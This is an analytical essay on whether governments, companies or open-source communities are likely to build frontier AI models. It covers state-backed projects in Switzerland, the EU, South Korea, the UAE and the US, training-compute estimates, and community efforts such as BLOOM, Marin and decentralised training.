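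### The state as an early investor

The economist Mariana Mazzucato goes further. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that governments take the early risks in many technologies and that companies later collect most of the reward. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on the internet and GPS. Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) apply the idea to AI. They argue that large public investments with a clear mission can create new markets and draw in private firms, and that leaving the direction of AI to big corporations has produced infrastructure that serves insiders.

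In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, Mingardi argues that Mazzucato's evidence is shaky because it comes only from the United States in the twentieth century and counts the unintended effects of government spending as industrial policy. The internet partly supports his second point, since ARPA wanted researchers to share computers and had no plan for online shopping. But NSF did set out to create a commercial industry, which supports Mazzucato. Airbus also counts against his argument, because European governments planned it as a commercial venture from the start.

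The economist Arthur Diamond raises a different objection, about capacity, in the IMF's profile of Mazzucato (2020). He argues that innovation comes from entrepreneurs who know a problem closely and can follow hunches, and that government decision-makers lack the detailed information and the freedom to do this. His objection is most convincing when officials choose the product themselves, and less so when they leave the engineering to a company, as they did with DuPont at Hanford.

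These writers disagree less than they seem to about who sells AI. Mazzucato wants the state to shape markets and get a better return on its investment, which it can do without selling AI itself.

Her account also fits AI less well than it fits the internet. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, points out that the state moved first on the internet while private investors waited to see whether it would be profitable. With AI, the commercial potential was visible early, and a few technology firms already had the data and engineers, and later the compute. Public grants supported university research on neural networks for decades, but private laboratories used private money to turn that research into large language models. NSF had to decide when to leave a market it had helped to create, whereas a government that wants to sell AI now would have to enter one that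 companies already occupy.

### Reasons to build without a product to sell

States build many things that they never expect to sell, such as submarines and spy satellites. A government might want its own frontier AI for security, for prestige, or to avoid depending on a supplier that could raise prices or withdraw. The US Army has already faced high prices, though for narrower software. GAO reports that it rejected a proposal for AI in its new combat vehicles that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. None of these reasons for a government to build its own AI depends on having customers, so the commercialisation argument does not apply to them.

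Security is the strongest of the three incentives. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. Such a system could design weapons and other technologies faster than people can. If it could also improve itself, the first country to have it might gain a permanent lead. Governments exist largely to manage threats of this size. National security officials would probably notice the threat before elected politicians did, and would try to take control of the technology and stop others from getting it. They would have many options short of nationalising a company, starting with informal visits to its offices.

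The essay's precedents give mixed support. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and somewhat slowed the spread of missiles, but they failed to control cryptography. People can copy a finished AI system, as with cryptography, but making a new one takes large, visible facilities, as with nuclear weapons.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The paper also warns that a centralised project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would. The order that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 suggests that the US government is already willing to put security ahead of a company's sales.

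Those who expect private firms to dominate can reply that AI now improves through mass commercial use, which a closed state programme would give up. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users receives requests that no test team would think of, and its sales pay for the next model. The revenue seems to matter more, since Korinek and Vipra judge that user data is not the main source of improvement. A rich state could replace the revenue with taxes for as long as its legislature agreed. Replacing the users would be harder, but the state could hire testers, use the model across its own departments, or wait for companies to learn from their customers and then copy what the companies did.

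The reply would also be weaker if models did most AI research. Progress would then depend more on compute and on access to the best model, and a government could have both without selling anything to the public.

For now the reply does count heavily against a secret programme that excludes companies. Kim also notes that nuclear technology had a recognisable endpoint, while nobody knows where AI is heading. The Manhattan Project could stop once the bomb worked, but a state AI programme would have no such endpoint and would have to keep its funding and staff through successive changes of government.

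A partnership avoids much of this difficulty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a fully state-run American project very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of capacity. It expects the government to prefer a partnership that lets companies profit, because the government would need their willing help. The companies would keep their customers, and the government would gain influence over what they build. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, expects commercial incentives to shape how AI capabilities develop and spread. The government's influence could therefore matter if a military needs some capabilities that few paying customers want.

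### China directs the sector, but companies build the models

China's government is less reluctant than the American government to take part in commercial markets. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. State funds have since put tens of billions of dollars into chipmaking, and national and local governments support AI companies with investment and subsidised compute. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) uses the term "State-Corporate Fusion" for governments that have a large presence in private markets through investment funds and state-owned enterprises, which describes much of what China does. A government that owns shares in an AI company can profit from the company's sales, so the first premise of the argument does not hold there. China's government also does not have to win elections.

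Yet China's leading models come from companies. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced one of the largest models in the world, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are now much better known for their models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and neither it nor Moonshot existed when the government published its plan. Z.ai is closer to the state, having raised money from local governments, but it too is a company that sells products.

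This can be read in two compatible ways. The first is that the case for companies does not depend on American budget law, since even a powerful state with long-term funding gets its best models from firms that compete for users and engineers. The second is that China's government has never needed to build a model itself, because it can direct the companies that do. Under either reading, it is misleading to count a Chinese model simply as a win for private firms over governments, because the state helped pay for the industry and has considerable influence over it.

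The commercialisation argument gives good reasons why a government department is unlikely to sell a successful chatbot, but most of them no longer apply if the state works through a company, as European governments did with Airbus. The argument also does not establish that private firms will dominate, since it does not rule out that a state could build a frontier model for its own use if it felt threatened enough to pay for it, or take control of one that a company had built.

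## What have governments built so far?

Several governments have helped to make general-purpose models, and people use some of them for real work, but none has been the most capable in the world. Companies and universities did most of the building, while governments contributed money, computing time or, in the American case, scientific data and expertise. The projects also had different aims. South Korea wants models nearly as capable as the best, while Switzerland wanted one that anyone could inspect, so low test scores count more against the Korean project.

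### Europe's public models

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the most complete example of a public model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which provided time on its Alps supercomputer (technical report, *Apertus*, 2025). The federal universities also put more than 20 million Swiss francs into the wider programme, the Swiss AI Initiative. The team released Apertus on 2 September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, hoping to compete through openness and accessibility (Allen, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, 2025).

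The Swiss AI Initiative publishes the training data, code and methods for its Apertus models along with the weights. It left out material from websites that had opted out, removed personal information, and included text in more than 1,000 languages. In the developers' own tests, the larger model roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at general language tasks but did clearly worse on factual knowledge. When Apertus came out, Llama 3.1 was 13 months old and OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month earlier.

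Apertus had more than four million downloads after a year, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person or program can download a model many times. The Swiss AI Initiative offers clearer evidence of use, reporting that the canton of Ticino uses a version adapted for its translation work. Ibrahim found that Apertus had real uses but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

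The Apertus team sees little of what users do with copies of the model they run themselves. In September 2026 it arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). A public developer can therefore get some of the user data that commercial developers have, but it needs a company with a product to collect that data.

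Switzerland also relied on foreign suppliers. The American company HPE built Alps with Nvidia chips, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls both companies' technical help instrumental. Governments often call such projects "sovereign AI", meaning AI models or computing capacity under a country's own control. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, says in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. Switzerland can keep running Apertus whatever an American company decides, but it would struggle to train a successor without American chips.

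The European Union has spread its support more widely. In late 2024, three publicly supported teams released small multilingual models, the main ones with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center made Salamandra, a German consortium made Teuken-7B, and a group that included the Portuguese company Unbabel and several universities made EuroLLM-9B. EuroLLM's developers found that it performed about as well as Google's Gemma 2 of the same size, but neither was close to the best models of the time.

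OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, tries to bring some of this work together. Its twenty universities, companies and computing centres share a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and use public supercomputers. The consortium wants to make open models that cover all the EU's official languages. It planned its first main models for mid-2026 and the final ones for 2028. In 2025 it helped to release 38 reference models, each with about 2 billion parameters and most of them for a single language. These were meant to help researchers compare training data, not to compete with ChatGPT.

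### State support for national champions

South Korea set a more ambitious target. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Press reports put the budget at about 530 billion won, or $380 million. The ministry lends the teams chips, gives them data and helps them recruit. It planned to test them about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained in 2027.

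In January 2026 LG, SK Telecom and Upstage passed the first test. Naver failed because it had reused part of an Alibaba model, which the ministry did not accept as building from scratch. The ministry later added a start-up, Motif Technologies. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to train and run. It scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in January, against about 50 for the best closed model. The index isn't designed to be read as a percentage, but these scores are hard to reconcile with 95% of the frontier. LG's own comparison put K-EXAONE slightly ahead of a model Alibaba released in 2025.

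The companies can put the results into products they already sell to Korean consumers and businesses, so South Korea avoids much of the difficulty of having a ministry run a popular service. But it also pays firms to compete in a market where private customers might eventually have paid them anyway.

The United Arab Emirates came closest to the frontier, in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, released Falcon 40B that May, and it reached the top of a widely used ranking of open models. Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud, followed in September. On standard tests it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest in its Falcon-H1 series, from May 2025, had 34 billion parameters, and by then the institute reported more than 55 million downloads of the Falcon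 family. Abu Dhabi had also set up a company, AI71, to sell products based on Falcon.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, makes a separate family of models called K2, unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. In September 2025 the university and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and compared its mathematics scores with those of much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that the training data overlapped with the test questions and that the comparisons favoured K2 Think. The developers had built K2 Think on one of Alibaba's models, which South Korea's rules would not have allowed. In December the university released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch, and published its training data and code.

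### The Genesis Mission and Genesis-Science-1

The American effort involves far more money but builds fewer models of its own. The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy, which oversees 17 national laboratories, leads the mission. The department's first awards totaled $320 million, mostly for projects at those laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). By October 2026 the department had a first-year group of 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

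Industry is providing much of the rest. Seventy partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, which draws on a post by Nvidia, one of the partners. The department's own spending has been contentious. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission.

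Most of Genesis applies AI to science. The mission's agents run on leading American companies' reasoning models, according to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 Department of Energy fact sheet. EconoTimes reports that Gil expects the laboratories to adapt existing models with their own data and expertise rather than build leading ones independently. He also estimates that about 75% of the tokens used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers will have to come from open models, to keep costs down.

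The programme's closest thing to a general-purpose model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), which the department and Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced on 22 July 2026. GS1 is planned as a language model with about a trillion parameters for long scientific tasks, such as modernising old Fortran code, restarting a simulation that stopped halfway, or working out which of several conflicting logs to trust. Arcee AI promised in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) to release the weights "later this year" and said it would build GS1 on its next generation of Trinity models.

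Arcee does nearly all the work of making the model. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company is responsible for securing the compute, preparing the data, training the model and building the controlled software environment it will work in. The laboratories provide experimental data, simulation records and research software. Their scientists choose representative tasks, design the evaluations and decide whether the results are sound.

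There was still no sign of the weights in early December 2026. According to its portal for contributors, the Department of Energy gave outside groups until 28 August to deliver the first data for the main stage of training, and until 14 September for material used in later stages. It expected to take further contributions every three months. The August deadline left Arcee about four months to train on the first batch and meet its year-end target. This is possible, since the main training run for its previous large model took only about a month.

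Under this arrangement, a start-up has to find the compute for a department that owns some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world. Those supercomputers already serve many other projects, and the department may not have a team that can train large models as quickly as Arcee. Lack of money doesn't explain the arrangement. Arcee spent about $20 million on all its models in 2025, including salaries (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). The first Genesis awards were sixteen times as large.

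But the department may have been able to build the model itself and used a company because it judged that Arcee would be faster and cheaper. The laboratories also contribute unpublished scientific records and people who can tell whether a plausible answer is wrong, both of which Arcee would find hard to buy. The arrangement suggests that American state capacity is strong in data and evaluation and weaker, or at least less used, in training.

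The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes the laboratories' need to keep one version of GS1 on their own machines for years. Open weights would still let them do this.

An earlier agreement divided the work in a similar way. In May 2026 Reflection AI, another American start-up, agreed to supply open models that the department could customise for its data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Reflection would use the department's computers as its models were added to research projects. At the time, Reflection had not released a frontier open-weight model.

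Reflection published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that the company trained Beam, which has about 500 billion parameters, for two months on several thousand high-end chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that it scored about as well in Reflection's own tests as GLM-5.2, an open model that China's Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August. Reflection has also signed private compute deals worth $7.3 billion, mostly with SpaceX. The government has become an important customer, but it is not the main source of Reflection's computing power.

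### How much compute did these projects use?

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it processed:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. About two of these process the token, and about four adjust the weights. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations.

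Frontier developers rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models, so the table uses an outside estimate for one model, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The best models of late 2026 probably used more. All the compute figures in the table are estimates, and those marked "rough" depend on assumptions explained below.

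| Model | Release | Parameters | Estimated training compute | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 130 times as much |
| EuroLLM-9B (EU) | December 2024 | 9 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2,300 times as much |
| OpenEuroLLM, 38 reference models together | 2025 | 2 billion each | 5 × 10²² | 10,000 times as much |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times as much |
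| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 100 times as much |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | Around January 2026 | 236 billion, 23 billion per token | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 330 times as much |
| Beam (supplier to Genesis) | October 2026 | About 500 billion | 1 × 10²⁵ (rough) | 50 times as much |
| GS1 (Genesis) | No release by early December 2026 | About 1 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ (rough) | 125 times as much |

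The estimate for Beam assumes 5,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 60 days. The estimate for GS1 assumes that Arcee uses 20 trillion tokens and keeps the proportions of Trinity Large, its biggest model so far, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

State projects have fallen further behind because their budgets stayed much the same while frontier developers used more compute. GPT-4 used about six times as much compute as Falcon 180B, which came out the same year. Two years later, Grok 4 used 80 times as much as Apertus. Even if the Apertus team had used all of the roughly 10,000 suitable chips in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer for 100 days, it would have had only a fourteenth of Grok 4's compute.

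Better data and methods can make up for some of the difference in compute, but with a gap this large, it is unsurprising that these models scored well below the best closed ones.

### Did they achieve their own goals?

A model can be far from the frontier and still do what its funders wanted. The Swiss team set out to make a model that others could study and rebuild, and outsiders can check that it published what they need to do both. K2-V2 also does well by this standard.

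Language coverage is harder to judge. A model trained on 1,000 languages sees very little text in most of them. In the developers' tests, Apertus translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than a Llama model of the same size. That is a success for a public project, because Romansh has too few speakers to interest many companies. The case for public models is weaker in French or German, which the leading commercial models already handle well.

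There is little evidence so far that Genesis has raised scientific productivity, its main goal. An Nvidia executive quoted by EconoTimes said that in one project at Argonne National Laboratory, AI cut the time for materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. Nvidia has an interest in such claims because it sells the chips, and faster reporting doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. GS1 should be easier to judge, since its developers plan to have scientists check whether it can take research from plan to report and leave a record that others can reproduce.

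South Korea can't appeal to a different goal in the same way, because it chose a target close to the frontier. If it misses that target, it might still value having domestic suppliers, but that would be a more modest success than it aimed for.

### Proposals for something larger

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It later spoke of building up to five. Companies would provide most of the capital, and researchers, start-ups and other firms would share the machines. The Commission wants the centres to be capable of training frontier models, but the plan doesn't create a laboratory to build those models.

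One gigafactory would have far more computing power than Alps. Under the same assumption about chip speed as for Beam, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months, or less with newer chips, but this would use the whole centre.

Joshua Tan and co-authors, who support public AI, argue that Europe has already split its public compute among too many models. The teams behind EuroLLM, Teuken and Salamandra, for example, separately trained small models for many of the same languages. Merging the projects would have reduced this duplication, but the combined project would still have been too small. The three teams' main models used about 9 × 10²³ operations in total, around a seventh of what Apertus used. The objection to splitting compute matters more for gigafactories, which would be large enough to train a competitive model if governments could agree on who should build it.

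Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to settle that question by creating a single institution. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed an AI equivalent in January 2025 with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. It would pay for researchers as well as compute and aim for the frontier, with a focus on trustworthy AI. The Commission has started with a much smaller €107 million pilot called RAISE, which supports AI in science.

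CERN can take a decade to build an accelerator without losing researchers or users to a commercial rival, because no company sells particle collisions. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would have to compete for staff with companies that release a better model every few months. A budget of about €10 billion a year would have been impressive in 2024, but Anthropic now spends roughly that much on compute in a quarter.

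A third group of proposals treats public AI as infrastructure, like roads or libraries. Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator wants public bodies to own and operate parts of the AI supply chain, including cloud computing, data and model development, and wants the government to regulate private AI companies like utilities. Some versions of public AI include frontier models, while others only host open models at low cost.

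Lockwood objects that the public sector cannot duplicate on its own what the whole AI industry has built. In notes on the Vanderbilt proposal, Lockwood points out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already depend heavily on contractors for their supercomputers. Lockwood argues that a parallel effort to train frontier models would make no sense because it is "really expensive, even by government standards."

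The five projects mostly support this objection. Each relied on private firms for chips, engineers or both, and the largest has left the training of its main model to a start-up. They don't rule out that a rich state could pay for a frontier model, because none of these governments has tried to spend on that scale.

The objection is also much weaker against a public service that runs models other people have trained. Such a service avoids most of the fixed cost but still pays for every answer. At the 1 cent per request used earlier, $1 billion a year would buy 2.5 million requests a year for each of the 40,000 scientists and engineers at the American laboratories. Shared among the whole US population, it would buy less than one request per person per day.

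## Can open-source communities train frontier models?

Open-source communities have less money than any of these governments, but they have often built software with little. Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, began in 1991 as a student's project, and thousands of people have since improved it. A community that could build a frontier model the same way would not need a company's revenue or a government's budget.

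Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms that publish weights pay for training like any other company, so their success is not evidence that a community could train a frontier model. The models that universities, non-profits and volunteers have trained themselves are a better test.

### Why Linux is a poor guide

A programmer can change one part of Linux, rebuild the system on an ordinary laptop and soon see whether it works. By contrast, testing an idea for training a frontier model at full size takes thousands of chips for weeks. Smaller trials help. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, ran just over 1,000 of them to choose its latest mix of training data. But a method that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.

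Linux maintainers can also merge changes piece by piece. Code for a new device mostly sits in its own files, so a maintainer can read, test and reject it without disturbing the rest. But training a model adjusts billions of weights together, so nobody can contribute a few thousand weights that improve the model's Portuguese.

Developers can blend the weights of models that descend from the same parent, but the results are hard to predict. Marin used this technique and three others to make Snowball, a model it released in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a family tree of 14 models behind the released version, chosen from more than 100 attempts. Each generation was better overall, but most of the models got worse on at least some tests. In open-source software projects such as Linux, maintainers expect most patches not to break anything else.

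Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, as with Linux, but running the model is expensive. Marin's newest model has 535 billion parameters, which take up more than 500 gigabytes at one byte each, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

Linux also depends on company money, since Intel, Google, Red Hat and others pay many of its developers. But each company can pay a few engineers to work on the parts it needs, whereas most of the money for a training run has to be pooled before anyone knows how good the model will be.

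### Capital, feedback and the cost of serving users

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that open projects lack capital for pretraining, private data for post-training, and compute to serve users.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes thousands of chips, enormous datasets and engineers who can keep a large cluster running. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open projects, found that access to compute was one of the most critical barriers. It also found that supercomputing centres look for open projects as partners, because a big training run is a good test of their machines. Such partnerships have supported several of the best-known community models, but they provide far less than a frontier budget. Even *Concentration of power in AI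 is a risk, not a solution*, a 2026 essay that calls for a well-funded research commons, accepts that such a commons would not match the largest private laboratories.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Tan and colleagues stress that companies collect feedback from their users and keep it. Many open-source programmers now work with closed coding agents such as Claude Code, so their corrections may help train closed models. This matters less if Korinek and Vipra are right that user data is not the main source of improvement.

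I find a different explanation more convincing. Marin's co-founder Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could use text people had already put online for other reasons. Post-training needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, each with a goal, an environment, tools and a way to grade the result. Hardly anyone has had a reason to make these tasks and give them away.

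Working tasks are hard to find even in software, which should be the easiest field because programmers already record problems, fixes and tests. Researchers building the benchmark SWE-bench collected about 90,000 proposed code changes but could turn only 2,294 into working tasks. OpenAI then hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of those tasks. The developers flagged more than two-thirds as faulty, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500.

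A rich company can pay for this work over and over. Feuer reports that other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams, which Marin chose not to do. Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that the full process is quickly moving out of reach for anyone without a lot of money, as pretraining was in early 2023. Lambert thinks enough funding and commitment could solve this.

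Serving users is the least serious of the three barriers to training a frontier model, because commercial hosts can run an open model for anyone who pays. Tan and colleagues reply that hosts can change their terms or stop. Running the model is also part of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training favours whatever worked best. Generating the attempts can take more chip time than adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

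### From near-parity in 2022 to a gap of hundreds

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord in 2020, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips. In EleutherAI's tests, the model scored between the two largest versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Training it took about a fifth of the compute used to train the largest version.

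BLOOM came closer that July. It was built by BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3 and took slightly more compute to train, but it came two years later. By then OpenAI had improved GPT-3 with human feedback, and a Stanford comparison that autumn ranked the improved version far above BLOOM. BigScience had roughly matched the pretraining of a leading closed model, but BLOOM trailed, partly because of post-training.

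No community kept up with the next jump in spending. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 50 times as much compute to train as BLOOM. EleutherAI's next major release, Pythia, was a set of small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, designed for studying how models learn.

The table shows compute estimates for each community model, based on the formula used for the government projects. The last column compares each estimate with the compute of a leading closed model of the time, except in the Marin row, which uses Grok 4, from 2025, as the earlier table does.

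| Model | Date | Parameters | Estimated training compute | Main source of compute or funding | Closed model used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 6 × 10²² | CoreWeave | 5 times as much (GPT-3) |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | French government | 6 times as much (Google's PaLM, then unreleased) |
| Pythia 12B | April 2023 | 12 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | Stability AI | 1,000 times as much (GPT-4) |
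| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Ai2 and its donors | 450 times as much (Grok 4) |
| Marin 535B | Pretraining finished November 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion per token | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Huang Foundation | 200 times as much (Grok 4) |

Ai2, the non-profit behind the OLMo models, is much richer than EleutherAI was. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over several years, which is what Anthropic now spends on compute in a day and a half.

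Outsiders can trace Ai2's *Olmo 3*, released in November 2025, back to its training data, which they can't do with any of the leading closed models. But Olmo 3 was far less capable. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Ai2 reported about 58% for its larger reasoning model. Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, which it had launched two days earlier.

Ai2's newest language models are much smaller. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a suite of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) says they are meant for researchers with modest computing resources, as Pythia was.

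### Marin's attempt to get closer

Marin is a more ambitious project, which Hall and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang started in 2024. The team publishes its code, data and experiments, including failed ones, as it works. Its first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. Training for the next model, with 32 billion parameters, started on spare chips that Google could take back at any moment, and one full-time employee looked after the run. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it "somehow limped across the finish line". Hall concluded that the team had gone about as far as it could with one employee and borrowed machines.

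Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit, and grew to ten full-time staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the compute for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model through their foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run used 768 advanced Nvidia chips for about 80 days. At an illustrative price of $4 per chip per hour, that much compute would cost about $6 million.

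The model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 but still has to go through post-training, so it is too early to say how far behind it is. As a rough guide, Feuer estimates that Snowball trails the best open-weight models of similar size by nine to fifteen months, and those models themselves trail the closed frontier.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains that the team wanted its model to approach the frontier, not to become users' first choice. A research model is still useful if it comes close to the best, while a model that people choose for being the best loses most of its value if it comes second. The team therefore avoided risky designs that might have failed before its December deadline.

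Marin's engineering looks good. Its two previous large runs finished within 1% of their targets for loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This suggests that a lack of skill isn't stopping the project from using ten times as many chips. However, pretraining loss is a weak predictor of how well a model will do long tasks after post-training, and Marin has much less experience with post-training.

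It's also debatable how far Marin is a community project, because it is still mainly a small professional laboratory that works in public. Anyone can join its discussions, but Feuer notes that Snowball was the first release with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Most of these outside researchers worked on post-training, where a small group can try an idea without paying for a new pretraining run.

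### Where communities did catch up

Communities have done much better with models that connect pictures and text. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. OpenAI published the weights but kept its 400 million captioned images private. LAION, a German non-profit, responded by compiling a public list of more than 5 billion images and captions from the web. Researchers used LAION's data to train open versions of CLIP, called OpenCLIP, many of them on public supercomputers.

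In September 2022 one of these recognised 78% of the pictures in a standard test without having studied the test's categories, compared with 76% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. Tan and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, say that LAION's models matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories when they came out. The word "similar" matters because Google had already reported about 86% for a model it didn't release. Still, LAION's result was a success. Its equivalent model for sound, CLAP, had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

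These models had advantages that a general-purpose agent lacks. All three barriers were low, since training took far less compute than GPT-4's, the captions were already on the web, and the models were useful with little or no post-training. They were also small enough for people to run on their own machines.

### Training one model over the internet

If no community can afford a large data centre, perhaps thousands of people could each contribute some chips, but communication between the chips would be too slow for ordinary training. In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model, work on different text, and share their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Each exchange takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), one exchange would take about eight days over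 a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At that rate, the full run of about 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years.

Decentralised training gets around this by communicating less often. Each site r starts with the shared weights θ, trains alone for many steps, and ends up with its own weights θᵣ. It then sends the others its total change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. With R sites, the new shared weights are:

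θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R)/R

Here α sets the size of the update, and when α is 1 the sites average their weights. In a 2023 experiment called DiLoCo, Google DeepMind researchers let sites train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

The sites can also compress what they send. For Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe as the largest run of this kind so far, each site trained for 30 steps at a time. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and saved the rest for later rounds. Each change took 14 bits, 12 for its position and 2 for its value, instead of the usual 32 bits for every one of the 4,096:

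(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

A full exchange of 288 gigabytes therefore shrank to about 2, which the same home connection could upload in under five minutes.

Anyone could join the run, so the network also had to guard against faulty or dishonest work. It tested each participant's changes on samples of text to see whether they improved the model, and rewarded useful contributions through a blockchain. But each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. The resulting model was roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023.

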